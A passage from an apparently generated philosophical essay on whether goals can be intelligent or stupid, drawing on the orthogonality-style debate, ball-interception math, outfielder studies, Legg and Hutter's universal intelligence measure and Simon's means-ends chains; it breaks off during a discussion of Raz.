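# Must an intelligent agent have an intelligent goal? How goals are judged and ranked by higher goals

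## What does it mean to call a goal intelligent or stupid?

Many definitions of intelligence treat it as skill in reaching goals. A goal here is any state of affairs or activity that an agent's behaviour aims at, and the agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. Skill in reaching a goal doesn't show whether the goal is worth reaching. Yet people often call goals themselves sensible, stupid or crazy, and they seem to mean something by it.

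What it means to call a goal intelligent or stupid is a question for the philosophy of practical rationality, which studies rationality in what people do and intend. Almost everyone in the field agrees that a rational agent takes suitable means to her ends, or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls this part of rationality instrumental rationality. It also discusses a much more ambitious view, instrumentalism, which holds that taking suitable means is all there is to practical rationality. If instrumentalism is true, an agent can make mistakes in pursuing her deepest goals, but the goals themselves are neither rational nor irrational. If it is false, some goals may be mistakes even when the agent pursues them flawlessly.

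Most of the problem came up in a short exchange on a blog in 2008. On 26 August, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, published a post titled "Dreams of AI Design". He argued that people who think they know how to build a thinking machine are often relying only on their own sense of what thinking is like. The commenters began to discuss what intelligence is, and one of them, Andy Wood, proposed that an entity is intelligent to the extent that it can pursue goals in some environment. By that standard, fish and insects are intelligent, and so is a machine that can detect a rolling ball, compute its path and intercept it.

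Another commenter objected that a creature might engage in goal-directed activity without actually having the goal, and asked, "what if the very goal of intercepting the ball is not intelligent?" This commenter preferred to define intelligence as cognitive ability, which an agent can use for many different goals, and added that someone with better mental abilities will be better at both pursuing goals and working out which ones to pursue.

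Wood answered the first complaint by treating conscious intention as a more sophisticated way of aiming at goals, so that a machine can aim at the ball without it. He answered the second in one sentence, saying that if someone characterises intercepting the ball as unintelligent, that is true relative to some other goal that supersedes it. He wrote "characterized (not defined)", presumably meaning that anyone may call the goal stupid as long as that judgement does not become part of the definition of intelligence, where it would prevent the machine from counting as intelligent.

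Wood claims that a goal is intelligent or unintelligent only relative to some superseding goal, meaning one that ranks above it and gives us grounds to judge or override it. We can call this general claim the relative-judgement reply. For example, a dog's chasing a ball into traffic is foolish relative to the goal of staying alive. Wood did not argue for the claim, and it is less obvious than this example makes it seem. Before testing it, it helps to know what the other commenter was complaining about, because the question about the ball can be read in at least three ways.

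### Too simple, badly chosen, or a sign of a dull mind

Someone might mean that intercepting a ball is too simple to count as intelligent. People do stop calling behaviour intelligent once they see how simple the process behind it is. *7.9 INTENTIONS*, a section of Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, starts with a ball rolling down a slope. The ball seems to try to get around obstacles, and an observer who had never heard of gravity might think it had the goal of moving down. Minsky then turns to Builder, a system that stacks blocks into towers. If someone takes its blocks away, it takes them back, and it builds another tower if the first is knocked down. Builder seems smarter than the ball because it overcomes more complicated obstacles, but the difference shrinks once we know how Builder works.

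On this reading, the complaint is about the machine's behaviour or the mechanism behind it, not its goal. Answering it would take a theory of what intelligence is and how little of it a thing can have. Wood thought intelligence was a matter of degree, with the fly well below the human but on the same scale. One could also reject the question. *How do you define intelligence in the context of behaviour?* (Cashin-Garbutt and Kim, 2023) collects answers from thirteen neuroscientists, one of whom replied that behaviours are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, only adapted for a particular purpose. If so, a behaviour can't be called unintelligent for being simple, but whether its purpose was good remains an open question.

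A different critic might mean that intercepting balls is a poor goal to have chosen. Suppose a small company spends its whole research budget on a ball-catching robot that nobody wants to buy. Even if the robot catches very well, the critic can fault the company for choosing this project over its other options. The robot isn't at fault, since it chose nothing. To assess the criticism, we need a standard for ranking the options, and we need to know whose standard it is. Wood would say that the project is stupid relative to the company's goal of staying in business, and that without some such goal, calling it stupid would mean nothing.

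Or the critic might be inferring something about the agent: that a being which wants to intercept balls, and wants nothing else, must be rather dim. This inference depends largely on the being having no other goals, because a goalkeeper also wants to intercept balls and nobody thinks less of her for it. The other commenter's remark that better minds are better at working out which goals to pursue tends to support the inference. If the remark is right, a bad goal is evidence of a weak mind, much as a bad opening is evidence of an inexperienced chess player.

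This last complaint needs yet another kind of answer, an account of how minds and goals are related, which the relative-judgement reply does not supply. A person could accept that every verdict on a goal is relative to a higher goal and still believe that agents tend to end up with certain goals and drop others as they become more capable, or she could deny both claims.

These complaints should be kept apart because they can lead to different judgments of the same case. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a conversation between the writer Luke Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, includes a good example. Goertzel had long described intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. On that view, he says, it does not matter what a system's goal is, as long as the goal is complex and the system achieves it. The goal might be to reshape every molecule in the universe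 into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel brings this up while discussing a limitation in how people currently model intelligence.

The Mickey Mouse project is far from simple, but most people would call it an absurd thing to want. Intercepting a ball is simple, and it is an excellent thing to want when the ball is rolling towards a toddler at the top of the stairs. Simplicity and foolishness are therefore different properties of a goal. The Mickey Mouse system also casts doubt on the inference from a bad goal to a weak mind, since a system that could rearrange the universe would have enormous skill. A critic who still calls it unintelligent must explain what it lacks other than the ability to achieve its goal.

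### Goals for the sake of other goals

The complaint about poor choice looks different depending on what the goal is for. A woman runs for the bus. She wants to catch it because she wants to be at work on time, and she wants to be at work on time because she wants to keep her job. In the evening she plays the cello, and if someone asks what the playing is for she may have nothing to say except that she likes to play. Catching the bus is an instrumental goal, one that she pursues because it helps her to reach another. Playing the cello is a final goal, one that she pursues for its own sake. (Some authors write "terminal goal" or "ultimate end" for the same thing.)

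Whether a goal is instrumental or final depends on its place among the agent's other goals, so the same activity can serve either kind or both. A professional cellist may play a piece purely for the fee, while someone else plays it for its own sake. Many people walk to work both to get there and because they enjoy the walk.

An instrumental goal also doesn't have to cause the thing it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other ways in which a means can help to bring about an end. Flicking a switch causes the light to come on, but playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it, and a vaccination helps someone to finish the school year by preventing an illness that might have stopped her. Often a means offers only some chance of success. Someone else's goal may therefore look pointless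 because the observer has missed how it serves another goal.

Instrumental goals can be stupid, and it is usually easy to say why. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who ought to take a job in Alaska and can get there either by flying or by travelling free on a merchant ship. Flying would work, but the ticket costs more than the job will pay. If the point of the job is the money, flying there is a stupid goal because the person would end up losing money.

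A cellist whose final goal is to play cannot have misjudged how well playing serves some further purpose, because it has none. A critic who still calls her goal stupid might mean that playing gets in the way of other things she cares about more, or that cello playing is not worth caring about. The cellist could check the first criticism against her own priorities, but the second assumes a standard that does not depend on them.

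The commenter's claim that better minds are better at working out which goals to pursue could be about instrumental goals or final goals, and the commenter did not say which. If it is about instrumental goals, it is close to a truism, since choosing good intermediate goals is a large part of being good at reaching further ones. Wood could accept that version without conceding anything. The claim is contentious if it is about final goals, because it then implies that there is something to get right about what to want for its own sake, and that intelligence helps one get it right.

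### Being coherent and having good reasons

The word "rational" is also ambiguous, and this affects almost every argument about whether a goal can be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions someone might mean by asking what it would be rational for a person to do. One is what would make the person's attitudes and actions fit together, which is a question about rational coherence. The other is what the person has reason to do, or ought to do, which is what people ask when they deliberate or want advice. A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, but it may not settle the matter. Good company is a reason to stay at a party, but an early train tomorrow may be a better reason to leave.

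Coherence between means and ends is a modest demand. In the encyclopedia's formulation, a person is instrumentally incoherent when she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. So a traveller who intends to reach Alaska but refuses to fly is not incoherent if she believes that she could go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain she knows it will cause, because she will get the tooth out without intending it. A first-year doctoral student who intends to get the degree need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz notes that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

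If coherence requires so little, people will often be coherent in doing things they have no good reason to do. Three examples from the encyclopedia show how acting coherently can differ from doing what one has good reason to do.

A smoker wants to be healthy more than he wants anything else. Out of habit he forms the intention to have a smoke, and since he believes he must light up to do so, he intends to light up. That intention fits his intention to smoke, but it doesn't fit his wants as a whole. According to one theory of reasons, a person ought to do whatever would best satisfy his strongest present desires taken as a whole, given what he believes about his situation. On that theory, the smoker ought not to intend to light up. Wood can easily explain this case, because having a smoke is a stupid goal relative to one the smoker himself ranks higher.

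In another example, a woman wants a gin and tonic above all else. She picks up a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin, and intends to mix it with tonic. Her intention fits all her desires and beliefs, so she is fully coherent. But if reasons depend on her actual circumstances, she has no reason to mix that drink. Her instrumental goal is terrible. It would still be odd to call her stupid for it, because she may have reasoned perfectly well from a false belief about the bottle. So a bad goal does not always show that an agent lacks intelligence.

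Finally, there is the madman, who wants above all, and for its own sake, to set off a nuclear war. He knows that only a certain button will do it, and he intends to press it. This time there is no false belief and no stronger desire against pressing it, so he is fully coherent.

Philosophers who hold a desire-based theory, on which an agent's reasons depend on what the agent wants, seem to have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that the madman ought to press it. On a value-based theory, the ends he has reason to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of his desires, so presumably he ought not to. The encyclopedia uses the example to show that an agent's ends can be coherent without his having reason to pursue them, and does not treat it as a refutation of either theory. A desire-based theorist can reply that the madman is dangerous and wicked, that everyone else has excellent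 reasons to stop him, and that saying he also has a reason to stop himself adds only emphasis.

The relative-judgement reply is harder to apply to the madman than to the smoker. Wood's sentence does not specify whose goal must supersede his. If it must be one of his own, there isn't one, because nothing he wants ranks above the war. If it can be someone else's, his goal is foolish relative to the goal of staying alive, which most of us have. But he may not share that goal, and he could accept the verdict without seeing any reason not to press the button. A value-based theorist would add that neither reading explains what is wrong with his goal, since on her view the badness of nuclear war counts against pressing the button whatever anybody wants.

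None of this makes the madman unintelligent. He understands the button, the war and the connection between them. Anyone who calls his goal stupid, rather than evil or insane, has to say what the madman has failed to understand.

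## Is a machine that intercepts a ball intelligent?

To judge whether Wood's ball-catching machine is too simple to count as intelligent, we need to know how much it has to do. We can work that out for a small case.

### Catching a ball with and without prediction

A ball starts at the point (0, 0) and rolls along the x-axis at 2 metres per second. The machine starts at (4, 3), with distances in metres, and moves at 1.5 metres per second. After t seconds the ball is at (2t, 0), and the machine can have travelled 1.5t metres. If the machine drives straight to a meeting point, the two arrive together when its starting distance from that point equals 1.5t. By Pythagoras' theorem, this means that

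(2t − 4)² + 9 = (1.5t)²

Multiplying out gives 1.75t² − 16t + 25 = 0, which has two solutions, t = 2 and t ≈ 7.14. The machine should use the earlier one. It drives 3 metres straight towards the x-axis and meets the ball at (4, 0) after 2 seconds. It could also drive to any point that the ball will pass between 2 and 7.14 seconds, and wait there. After 7.14 seconds, the machine can no longer reach the ball, because the ball is faster.

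This is school algebra, and a cheap computer can do it almost instantly. But the prediction matters, because a machine that always drives towards the ball's present position never gets closer than about 96 centimetres. It sets off to the left, has to turn round as the ball rolls past, and ends up chasing it from behind.

A machine can also intercept the ball without predicting where it will be. On the path that intercepts the ball, the ball always lies in the same direction from the machine. At the start it is 4 metres to the left and 3 metres down, and one second later it is 2 metres to the left and 1.5 metres down, which is half as far in the same direction. So the machine can close in on the ball and, whenever the ball's direction begins to drift, turn to cancel the drift. Engineers use a version of this rule called proportional navigation, in which the pursuer turns at a rate proportional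 to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates.

Baseball outfielders may do something similar when they run to catch a fly ball. S. Chapman published one possible rule in a physics journal in 1968, for balls that come straight at the fielder. If we ignore air resistance, a ball that stays in the air for T seconds has a height of ½gt(T − t) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is u, it still has a horizontal distance of u(T − t) to go. For a fielder standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the angle at which he looks up at it is its height divided by this distance, or gt/(2u), which grows at a steady rate.

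A fielder in the wrong place sees the growth speed up if the ball will fly over him and slow down if it will land in front of him, according to *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics*, which writes the rule as a control law. He only has to run backwards or forwards until the growth is steady. Researchers call this optical acceleration cancellation.

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, doubted that fielders use this rule, because people judge acceleration poorly by eye. People are much better at noticing a curve, so McBeath and his colleagues proposed that a fielder runs in a way that makes the ball seem to climb in a straight line against the background. If its path begins to curve towards the ground in front of him, he must run further forward, and if it curves up over his head, he has run too far forward.

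The researchers ran two experiments, each with two college students who had some experience in the outfield. In one, they filmed from a tower as the fielders ran for balls launched from about 50 metres away. In 71% of the 28 catches analysed, the running path curved significantly, and in 75% the fielder's speed varied significantly, as the straight-line rule predicts. Only 3% showed the constant speed that the researchers expected from acceleration cancellation. In the other experiment, the fielder carried a camera on his shoulder to record roughly what he saw. Over 27 catches, the straight-line model accounted for a median of 96% of the variance in the angle at which the ball appeared to climb.

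With so few fielders, this is suggestive at best. The shoulder camera also recorded the tangent of the upward angle growing at an almost constant rate, as Chapman's rule requires, so the experiment does not clearly favour either rule. *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use* makes a similar objection to later work by Shaffer and McBeath, arguing that their fielders were following the acceleration cue.

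A study at Brown University (2010) tested the theories by having eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players run after virtual fly balls while wearing head-mounted displays. The researchers concluded in favour of acceleration cancellation. They wrote that sight guides the fielder continuously "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2010).

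Some researchers still think that fielders predict. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes the view of Chodosh and colleagues that a real fielder such as Willie Mays looks at the ball, works out where it will come down, runs there at full speed and waits. McBeath and his colleagues had noticed that fielders instead tend to catch the ball on the run. *The predictive outfielder* argues that the optical rules leave out the prediction needed to allow for the time the body takes to carry out a movement.

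We don't need to know who is right about outfielders to judge Wood's machine. The machine computes the ball's path, but a device can catch a ball without doing that, by following a rule that involves no prediction. Some animals may also follow such a rule. McBeath and colleagues mention research on a species of fish and on houseflies, which seem to follow moving targets by controlling the angle at which they see them.

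If following a simple rule disqualifies the machine, it also disqualifies the outfielder's run, supposing he uses such a rule. Someone could accept that and say that the run is an unintelligent thing which an intelligent person does. But then the outfielder is presumably intelligent because of the other things he can do, and the machine would fail to be intelligent because it can do nothing else.

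### Whether the machine has a goal

The critic in the 2008 exchange also complained that a creature might engage in goal-directed activity without having the goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, offers one answer by explaining purpose in terms of feedback. A system behaves purposefully, in the sense that interested them most, when signals from the goal keep correcting its behaviour along the way. They treated prediction as a refinement of this. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while a simpler creature may only follow its target.

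To see the difference feedback makes, suppose that after one second the ball rolls onto grass and slows to 1 metre per second. A machine that solved the equation at the start and then switched off its sensors still drives to (4, 0), arrives on schedule and closes its gripper on nothing, because the ball is a metre away. A machine that keeps the ball in a constant direction turns slightly to the left and meets it at about (3.15, 0), a little over two seconds after setting off. It is natural to say that the second machine was aiming at the ball. The first was aiming only at a spot on the floor, although its designer was aiming at the ball.

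On this account, the machine can aim at the ball without thinking about balls, much as Wood said. But a thermostat also uses feedback, and not everyone will agree that it has goals.

Recent work on artificial agents suggests that the answer may not depend on the machine alone. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses in order to reach that goal. They argue that checking these conditions requires first making some choices, such as where to draw the boundary and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame, and they think that whether a system is an agent at all depends on the frame.

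They argue that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so. A rock might have the goal of rolling down the hill, or of convincing everyone who looks at it that it is a rock. Observing more behaviour does not remove the problem. Researchers who try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour have long known that any behaviour fits the hypothesis that the system gets zero reward whatever happens, because no action would then be better than another.

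So we need some further principle to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary, which may be too strong. They themselves mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we treat a system as having goals when this helps us explain or predict what it does. If we suppose that the feedback machine is after the ball, we can predict what it will do on grass, or when someone kicks the ball back the other way. Supposing that the rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill adds nothing to what we already know from gravity. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame we could defend, and their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof, so the question is still open.

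A critic who calls the machine's goal unintelligent must first say what the goal is. "Intercept the ball" and "keep the ball in the same direction while closing in" describe the machine's behaviour equally well most of the time, but they imply different behaviour when the ball is impossible to reach. McBeath and his colleagues think that their rule, which is to keep the ball's image climbing in a straight line, explains why outfielders sometimes run into walls while chasing balls they could never have caught. Running into the wall is foolish if the goal is to catch the ball, but a fielder whose goal is to follow the rule may be doing well until he hits the wall.

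People sometimes see that a ball is out of reach, and this seems to take more than the rule for running. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, point out that acceleration cancellation does not cover whether a ball can be caught, and conclude that fielders do not base that judgement on it. A machine with only the rule for running would keep chasing every ball, even those it could not reach.

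### Measuring success across many goals

If the machine's weakness is that it can do only one thing, a good definition of intelligence ought to reflect that. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

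The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, understood as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
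- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score, its "universal intelligence".

The score is therefore a weighted sum of the agent's performance in all environments. Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts for 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits for about a millionth. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent that expects the world to be simple until it learns otherwise will tend to score well. The measure is a definition and not a practical test, because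 no program can calculate K for every environment.

A specialist gets a low score, as Legg and Hutter show with the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It would collect a lot of reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue would collect little anywhere else. They give it a lower score than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. By the same reasoning, a machine that can only intercept balls gets a very low score. The person who thought it too simple to be very intelligent was therefore largely right, but its score is low because it is narrow, and a more sophisticated method of catching would hardly raise it.

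The goal enters the formula only through the rewards. Legg and Hutter wanted to give the agent a goal without explaining it in words, since some agents, such as dogs, would not understand the explanation. In their framework the agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it. If one environment rewarded the agent for stopping a ball and another, otherwise identical, rewarded it for letting the ball roll past, the programs for the two would be about equally long. Both would therefore count about equally toward the score, whether or not anyone ought to stop the ball. A machine that always stops the ball does well in only one of them, while a machine that learns from the rewards can do well in both.

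However, the measure does give agents lower scores for some bad choices of goal. Legg and Hutter describe an environment like a playground slide. At each step, an agent at the bottom can rest there for a small reward or climb up for no reward. After climbing, it slides down at the next step and gets sixteen times what it would have got by resting during that step. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom. Its score is lower because resting is a poor goal for an agent that wants reward and could be getting far more.

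This is an instrumental goal that is stupid relative to a further goal, which Wood's reply allows for. If the ball-catching machine had some further goal and intercepting balls did nothing to advance it, the machine would score lower on Legg and Hutter's measure. The further goal itself would never lower an agent's score. James Albus, an AI researcher, made the same structure explicit in his definition of intelligence. He defined success as achieving subgoals that support the system's "ultimate goal", but did not say what the ultimate goal should be.

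### Definitions that ask something of the goal

Goertzel defines intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, which does place a condition on the goal. The complaint that the machine's goal is too simple therefore has some basis, since intercepting a ball may not be complex enough to qualify. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, gives more weight to success in simpler environments.

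Complexity is an odd thing to require, though. Legg and Hutter point out that an extremely complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. A goal can also be both complex and easy. If the goal is to keep every grain in a sealed jar of sand exactly where it now lies, describing the arrangement would take volumes, but a machine could achieve the goal by doing nothing. If we require difficulty instead, we rule out the jar of sand but still admit any number of goals that are both difficult and pointless.

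In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said that the Mickey Mouse project is also, in a sense, a stupid goal. It seemed to him somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted an account of intelligence that could explain why some goals seem more stupid than others. Muehlhauser replied that he did not know what this meant. If Goertzel meant that the goal was stupid according to Goertzel's own goals, Muehlhauser agreed, but he said this had no bearing on whether it was intelligent for a different agent to pursue it.

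Muehlhauser again gave the relative-judgement reply. He added that "stupid", in Goertzel's sense, is not the opposite of "intelligent" as either of them had defined it. This seems right. Goertzel can't express his complaint about the goal using his own definition of intelligence, and being out of harmony with the cosmos is too vague to repair that definition.

Other definitions do include the worth of what the agent does. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Howard Gardner defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings". Stoddard, another psychologist, defines it as the ability to undertake activities with seven characteristics, one of which is social value. Under definitions like these,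 the critic can say that catching balls is not intelligent because it is not worth doing.

Such a definition makes the machine's intelligence depend on what people value. Under Gardner's wording, skill at catching fly balls could be part of an intelligence in a country that loves baseball, but the same skill would not be if nobody anywhere valued it. That may be acceptable in a theory of the talents that human societies develop, but it is less helpful for comparing a fly, a robot and a person. It also doesn't help the critic answer Wood's reply, because the goal is still good or bad relative to what some group of people values.

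One could also object to how the machine got its goal. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticise Legg and Hutter's and Goertzel's definitions for starting with the agent, its environment and its goal already in place. They argue that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that general intelligence begins before problem-solving, when the problem takes shape. Giving the agent a universal goal that includes all others wouldn't avoid this, since whatever it did to achieve some of them would get in the way of the rest. An agent needs a particular perspective before it can act intelligently, and Weinbaum and Veitas think that gradually acquiring one is itself a kind of intelligence. They compare it to how babies learn to talk, when at first nothing they say is clear.

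By this standard Wood's machine lacks something important, because its designer formed its goal. But this objection concerns only how the machine got its goal. If a person came to care about intercepting balls through years of reflection and play, Weinbaum and Veitas would have no reason to deny her intelligence, though other people might still think her goal a waste of time. Someone might also arrive at the Mickey Mouse project through a long and original process of making sense of the world. Weinbaum and Veitas's view supports an objection to ready-made goals, but it doesn't provide a way to identify foolish ones.

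The remaining definition, which the 2008 critic preferred, is cognitive ability that an agent can use for many different goals. This kind of definition is popular. Legg and Hutter include a statement by 52 experts that intelligence involves the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas and learn from experience. They think their own definition covers abilities like these, since such abilities help an agent succeed in many environments. They also admit that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, although nobody could observe its intelligence.

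This definition doesn't support the critic's own objection. A being that could reason, plan and learn superbly, and used all of these abilities to intercept balls, would be highly intelligent by this definition, whatever we thought of its goal. To conclude from the bad goal that the being lacks intelligence, the critic has to assume that better minds choose better goals, which doesn't follow from the definition.

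A critic who wants to call the machine less intelligent only because its goal is not worth having has to use a definition of intelligence that already mentions value, like Gardner's or Stoddard's. With such a definition, nobody could say how intelligent a machine was without first deciding whose values count. Wood therefore had a good reason to keep that judgement out of his definition, but he still has to explain how a higher goal can show that a lower one is stupid.

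## How does a higher goal make a lower one sensible or foolish?

Wood's reply is easiest to defend for instrumental goals, because whether one goal will help an agent reach another is a question of fact. The agent can be wrong about this, and others can point out her mistake without criticising anything she wants for its own sake.

Intercepting a ball can be a mistake of this kind. A tennis player is standing at the net when her opponent hits a hard, high shot towards her. She can reach the ball before it bounces, but she won't be able to run it down if she lets it pass. The shot has a 70% chance of landing out, so if she leaves it, she wins the point 70% of the time. If she plays it, the rally goes on and she wins the point 45% of the time. If she wants to win the point, she should leave the ball alone.

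We can define the worth of a lower goal g for a higher goal G as the difference that pursuing g makes to the chance of reaching G:

worth of g for G = (chance of G if the agent pursues g) − (chance of G if she does not)

The result lies between −1 and +1, and it is negative when pursuing g makes G less likely. For the tennis player, intercepting the ball is worth 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25. Over a hundred such shots, she would win about 25 fewer points by going for them all than by leaving them all.

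Now suppose the same player is coaching a beginner and wants to give him a long rally. If she plays the ball, the rally has a 0.9 chance of continuing, and if she leaves it, the rally ends. Relative to this goal, intercepting the ball is worth 0.9 − 0 = +0.9. The shot and her skill are the same, but intercepting the ball is now sensible because her higher goal has changed.

This gives the critic a definite answer. We can't say whether intercepting the ball is a sensible instrumental goal until we know what it is for, and then anyone can check. If a player wanted both to win the point and to please the beginner, both figures would be correct. She would still have to decide which goal ranks higher, which is a separate problem.

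Whether a goal is sensible also depends on the facts. If the shot had only a 30% chance of landing out, intercepting it would raise the player's chance of winning the point by 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. The goal of intercepting it would then be sensible rather than foolish, even though the player's purpose was the same.

The two chances in the formula have to describe the same occasion. People who carry umbrellas probably get wet more often than people who don't, because they carry them on rainy days, but an umbrella still helps them stay dry. It also matters whose information the chances reflect. If the player leaves the ball and it drops just inside the line, she loses the point, but leaving it was sensible given what she could see.

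### Bridles, letters and a ball over the fence

The idea that some goals set the standard for others is at least as old as Aristotle. At the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that each art has its own end, as medicine aims at health, and that some arts serve others. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves generalship, which aims at victory. Making the lightest possible bridle might be a good goal if the bridle is for a parade, but it is a poor one if the bridle is for a cavalry charge and would snap.

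Aristotle thinks that the ends of the higher art are more worth choosing than the ends below them, because people pursue the lower ones for the sake of the higher. Wood needs only the weaker claim that victory provides a standard for judging bridles. A bridle can be good or bad for winning a war whether or not the war is worth winning. The bridle-maker does not have to care about the war either. If he only wants to feed his family, making a strong bridle serves both his goal and the general's.

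In *Administrative Behavior*, a study of organisations first published in 1947, Herbert Simon (1997) describes the same structure in everyday actions. A man tightens his leg muscles to take a step, takes the step to get to a mailbox, goes to the mailbox to post a letter, and posts the letter to tell somebody something. Each goal serves a more distant one until the chain reaches what Simon calls a relatively final aim. Simon considers behaviour rational to the extent that it selects alternatives that help achieve goals the agent has already selected.

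According to *Administrative behavior, theory of*, TheorizeIt's summary of Simon's theory, people can evaluate an activity only against the goals above it. They can test a choice of means by experience, but can validate a choice of ends only by fiat or consensus.

In other work, Simon gives the example of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and the right number of calories. Once we know the prices and contents of the foods, we can calculate the answer. Someone who objects that the resulting meals taste awful may well be right, but he has added a goal that was not part of the problem.

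Simon's reason for treating ends differently came from logical positivism, which held that a factual statement must be testable by experience. Diamantopoulos (2007), in *Thoughts on logical positivism, Simon's decision theory and the Aristotelian teleology*, explains that Simon thought nobody could test an ethical claim this way or derive one from facts. Diamantopoulos objects that this view fits poorly with a chain of means and ends, in which every means is also an end for whatever lies below it. People therefore attach value to means as well, and he concludes that we cannot test means separately from the values they express.

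He is right that people often value their means. Simon himself mentions that a police force may catch criminals partly to protect the public and partly because it values catching and punishing them as an end in itself. If arrests did nothing for public safety, the force might still want to make them. But whether arrests make the public safer is a factual question, and people who disagree about the value of punishment can investigate it together. The relative-judgement reply depends only on such questions having answers.

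*Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017), a paper comparing human and machine intelligence, applies a similar idea to retrieving a ball. It treats intelligence as a property of actions, given a goal and a context. If two agents have the same goal and information, the more intelligent one is the one that achieves the goal using fewer resources, such as energy. If you kick a ball over a fence, the intelligent thing to do is to take the most direct route to it. But if the ball has landed in an angry neighbour's garden, it may be more intelligent to watch the garden first, or to take a roundabout route that gives you some cover.

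The higher goal, getting the ball back, is the same in both cases, and the neighbour makes the difference. To choose well, the agent therefore has to predict what each action will lead to, which Lawrence notes can be very hard. His example also shows that the worth formula leaves out how much energy an action takes. Two routes might both be certain to recover the ball, and so have the same worth for that goal, while one takes ten times as much energy. To prefer the one that takes less, the agent must also care about saving energy, or about something else she could do with it.

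### Judging a goal by something several steps above it

Simon's walker has a chain of several goals, and we may want to judge a low one by a goal near the top. This is simple when the lower goal g affects the top goal H only by making a middle goal G more or less likely. The worths then multiply:

worth of g for H = (worth of g for G) × (worth of G for H)

Suppose the tennis coach wants the beginner to come back next week. He will come back with a chance of 0.8 if the rally continues and 0.5 if it stops, so continuing the rally is worth 0.3 toward that goal. Intercepting the ball is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Calculating the chances directly gives the same result, since he returns with a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 if she intercepts the ball and 0.5 if she leaves it.

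Because the worth of a means is multiplied by the worth of its goal, an efficient means to a self-defeating goal is worse than an inefficient one. If a man hopes to impress his date by talking about himself, the better he is at steering the conversation to himself, the worse he will do. His skill harms him because talking about himself, the lower goal, works against the higher goal of impressing his date.

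The rule fails when the lower goal also affects the top one in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes an example from Ryan Millsap in which Kenny needs both a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would certainly give him a loaf, but it would use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake, so he couldn't make the display. Kenny would miss this if he checked each goal only against the one directly above it.

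### Whether reasons pass down to the means

The worth formula measures how much one goal helps another. To conclude that an agent should pursue the lower goal, we must also assume that a reason to reach the higher goal is a reason to do what helps reach it. Philosophers say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, but they disagree about when this happens.

Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, defends the "facilitative principle". If a person has an undefeated reason to do something, she has reason to follow any one, but only one, of the available plans that would help her do it. An undefeated reason is roughly one that no opposing reason overrides. The principle starts from a reason to pursue a goal, because Raz denies that merely having the goal gives anyone such a reason.

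He uses the example of visiting a friend in Covent Garden, London. He can go by underground, bus, taxi or on foot, so he has a reason to take the bus and an equally good kind of reason to walk. He doesn't have to do both. He has two hours and the journey takes an hour at most, so he isn't irrational for not having chosen yet. A higher goal can therefore make a lower one sensible without making it compulsory.

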